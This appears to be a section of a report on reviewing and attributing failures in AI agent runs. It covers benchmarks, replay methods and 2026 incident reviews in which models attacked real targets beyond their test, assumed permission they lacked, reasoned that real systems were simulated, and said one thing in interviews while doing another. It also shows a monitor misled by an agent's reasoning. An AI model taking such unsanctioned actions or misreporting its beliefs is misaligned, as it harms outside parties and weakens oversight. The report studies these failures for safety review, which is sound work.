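If an agent has attempted the same task several times, a reviewer can compare the attempts. In AISI's July test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other 34 runs could help a reviewer see what was unusual about the nine.

Reviewers usually learn more by comparing groups of runs than by looking for the first difference between a good run and a bad one, because repeated runs diverge early and many of the differences are harmless. For example, reviewers can see whether agents that checked the user directory succeeded more often. Even if they did, something else may explain both the checking and the success.

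A reviewer who looks only at outcomes may mistake an agent deterred by practical obstacles for one that exercised restraint. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated tests in which agents could attack a target outside their task. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 didn't go through with an attack, their reasoning mostly described it as harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 didn't, they had mostly met or expected practical obstacles. The researchers caution that some of the reasoning was mixed or hard to interpret.

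### Can a model find the responsible step?

The Who&When dataset was an early test of whether language models can do this work. Zhang and colleagues had three experts read 184 failed runs and name the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. Sometimes an expert had to revisit the websites an agent had used to see whether they lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion.

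Zhang and colleagues then tested models, mainly GPT-4o. On average, the best method for each question named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. These are the results for the Magentic-One runs, which were much longer than the others, when the model also knew the correct answer to the original task:

| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 55.2% | 5.3% |
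| One step at a time, until it saw a mistake | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the right step. When the model read the log all at once, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, so a person could at least use it to choose where to start reading.

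The models did better at finding patterns across many runs. Every method correctly picked out the web surfer, the agent that the experts had blamed most often. This could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but not an auditor who needs to know what caused one payment. The experts' labels are also doubtful in the runs that a content filter ended.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and later methods are better. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failed runs, labeled by planting faults and by replaying runs with changes. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%, and its feedback improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. A planted fault has a known location, but it may be easier to find than one an agent makes by itself.

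Rahman and colleagues showed that leading models still usually fail to find the first mistake in a run. Their roughly 2,500 runs had up to 200 steps, but averaged only 28 for software repair, 33 for command-line tasks and 10 for biological data analysis. Accuracy could be much lower on runs of thousands of steps.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, extend the problem from failures to any action, including successful ones and refusals. Each of the more than 1,300 runs in their benchmark is labelled with exactly one primary cause, such as a user's instruction or a tool's output. Some unsafe actions are also labelled with a chain of intermediate steps. If an agent copies a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes and later obeys it, the page is the primary cause and the note is an intermediate step. A model drafted the labels and people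 reviewed them.

One of the benchmark's two baseline methods removes one part of the history at a time and measures the effect on the action. A method like this can fail when the history contains the same information twice. If the malicious instruction is in both the web page and the notes, removing only one of them may not change the action, so both may appear irrelevant.

### There may be no single decisive step

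Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, or the earliest such step if there are several. The experts had to judge from the logs which step that was.

Other researchers define the important step differently. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which often comes before the step defined above. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) defines it as the step at which failure became inevitable. These three definitions can point to three different steps in the same run.

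Which error was decisive also depends on which failure the reviewer wants to explain. In the renamed-account run, the agent might have finished its task if it had sent its question to the real Alex Turner, so the misdirected message was arguably the decisive error for the unfinished task. But the renaming alone accounts for the unauthorized change to the user directory.

Some runs have no decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Suppose an agent places an order with the wrong price and the wrong delivery address. The order would still fail if only one mistake were corrected, so neither is decisive.

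Replays can help measure how much each step contributed to the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent make one decision again and measures how this changes the distribution of outcomes. The agent also remakes every later decision, so a better outcome may have nothing to do with the step under investigation. The method includes a rule to deal with this.

For errors that interact, it uses Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting each error over every possible sequence of corrections. In the example of the failed order, correcting the price first has no effect, and correcting the address then makes the order succeed. If the address is corrected first, correcting the price makes the order succeed. Each error therefore gets half the responsibility.

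Each error would also get half if correcting either one were enough. An engineer would have to correct both errors in the first case but only one in the second, so a report should include the results of the individual replays as well as the shares. *Causal Agent Replay* tested its method on artificial cases with known causes, so the method's accuracy on real failures is less certain.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone must actually run such a replay before blaming a failure on an earlier part of the run. Two incident reviews from autumn 2026 illustrate what replays can add to reading the record.

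### Anthropic's September review

In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

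To test the July explanation for Mythos 5, reviewers showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the context of its task.

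The reviewers then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and let the model continue for five turns. Stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. One edit stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and only that edit stopped the model's original plan in every replay.

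Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but continued, and the reviewers wanted to know why. In replays of the original transcript, the model interacted with the company's system 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice prohibiting access lowered the rate to 23%, and a more forceful note in the user's turn lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that the model continued because it assumed it had permission.

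Replays can also show that an outcome was unusual. In one transcript, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing the name of a real company, which looks like good judgment. When reviewers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Questioning the models was less informative because their answers depended on the wording. Opus 4.7 said it had authorization in 75% of samples, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read its answers.

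The review didn't find a definitive cause of the biased reasoning in the models' training, although it found evidence that more alignment training reduces such reasoning. The replays were limited because another model simulated the tool results and because each replay began partway through a run, so the replayed model may have been continuing behavior already in its context. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence on that question.

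### AISI's October investigation

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the most serious run from AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer. They summarized the transcript up to just before a key action and edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. Working from the summary, Mythos 5 then either continued the task for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools, or answered questions about it.

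With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 described continuing as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still continued in every replay. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

This shows that an agent can give the right answer in an interview and then do the opposite. Most of the other models showed the same discrepancy, but when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, it was clear in just three models.

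The researchers also compiled 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers use such assistants too. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", probably in favor of completing the task, but say their evidence that training caused it is relatively indirect.

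These replays exclude GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often. As models get better at recognizing simulations, replays may reveal less about what the models would do in a real environment.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the July incident on the same day. The two teams had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully separate reviews would provide. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review.

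### When the reviewer is also a model

Both investigations used models to classify text because there was too much for people to read. But the reasoning in a record can mislead a model that reviews it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

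Removing the reasoning isn't always better. The same monitor detected the research model's attack, but probably only because that model had written about the harm it caused. A reviewer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, then examine the steps where the results differ.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may share its mistaken assumptions. A model from another company might help, although it could have learned similar assumptions from similar data. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 correctly interpreted most of the evidence that the original had explained away, so some mistaken assumptions come from the agent's context.

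Model reviewers can also invent explanations. Wang and colleagues required their reviewer to cite a specific step for each event, so a program can check that the step exists and that any quotation from it is accurate. But the cited step may have had nothing to do with the failure. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs.

Wang and colleagues excluded seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass. A run of 100 million tokens is about 2,000 times that length, so a model would have to review it in parts and could miss the connection between a mistake in one part and its consequences in another.

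Anthropic's researchers read outputs their model graders had flagged but couldn't check every classification. They trust comparisons between versions of a transcript more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient is likely to skew the rates for both versions similarly.

To estimate what a model reviewer has missed, people also have to read steps it didn't flag. Suppose they read 300 random unflagged steps from a run of 5,000 and find nothing wrong. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged steps are bad, but that could still be about 50 steps. People can also plant known mistakes in copies of the record and count how many the reviewer finds, but this works only for the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.
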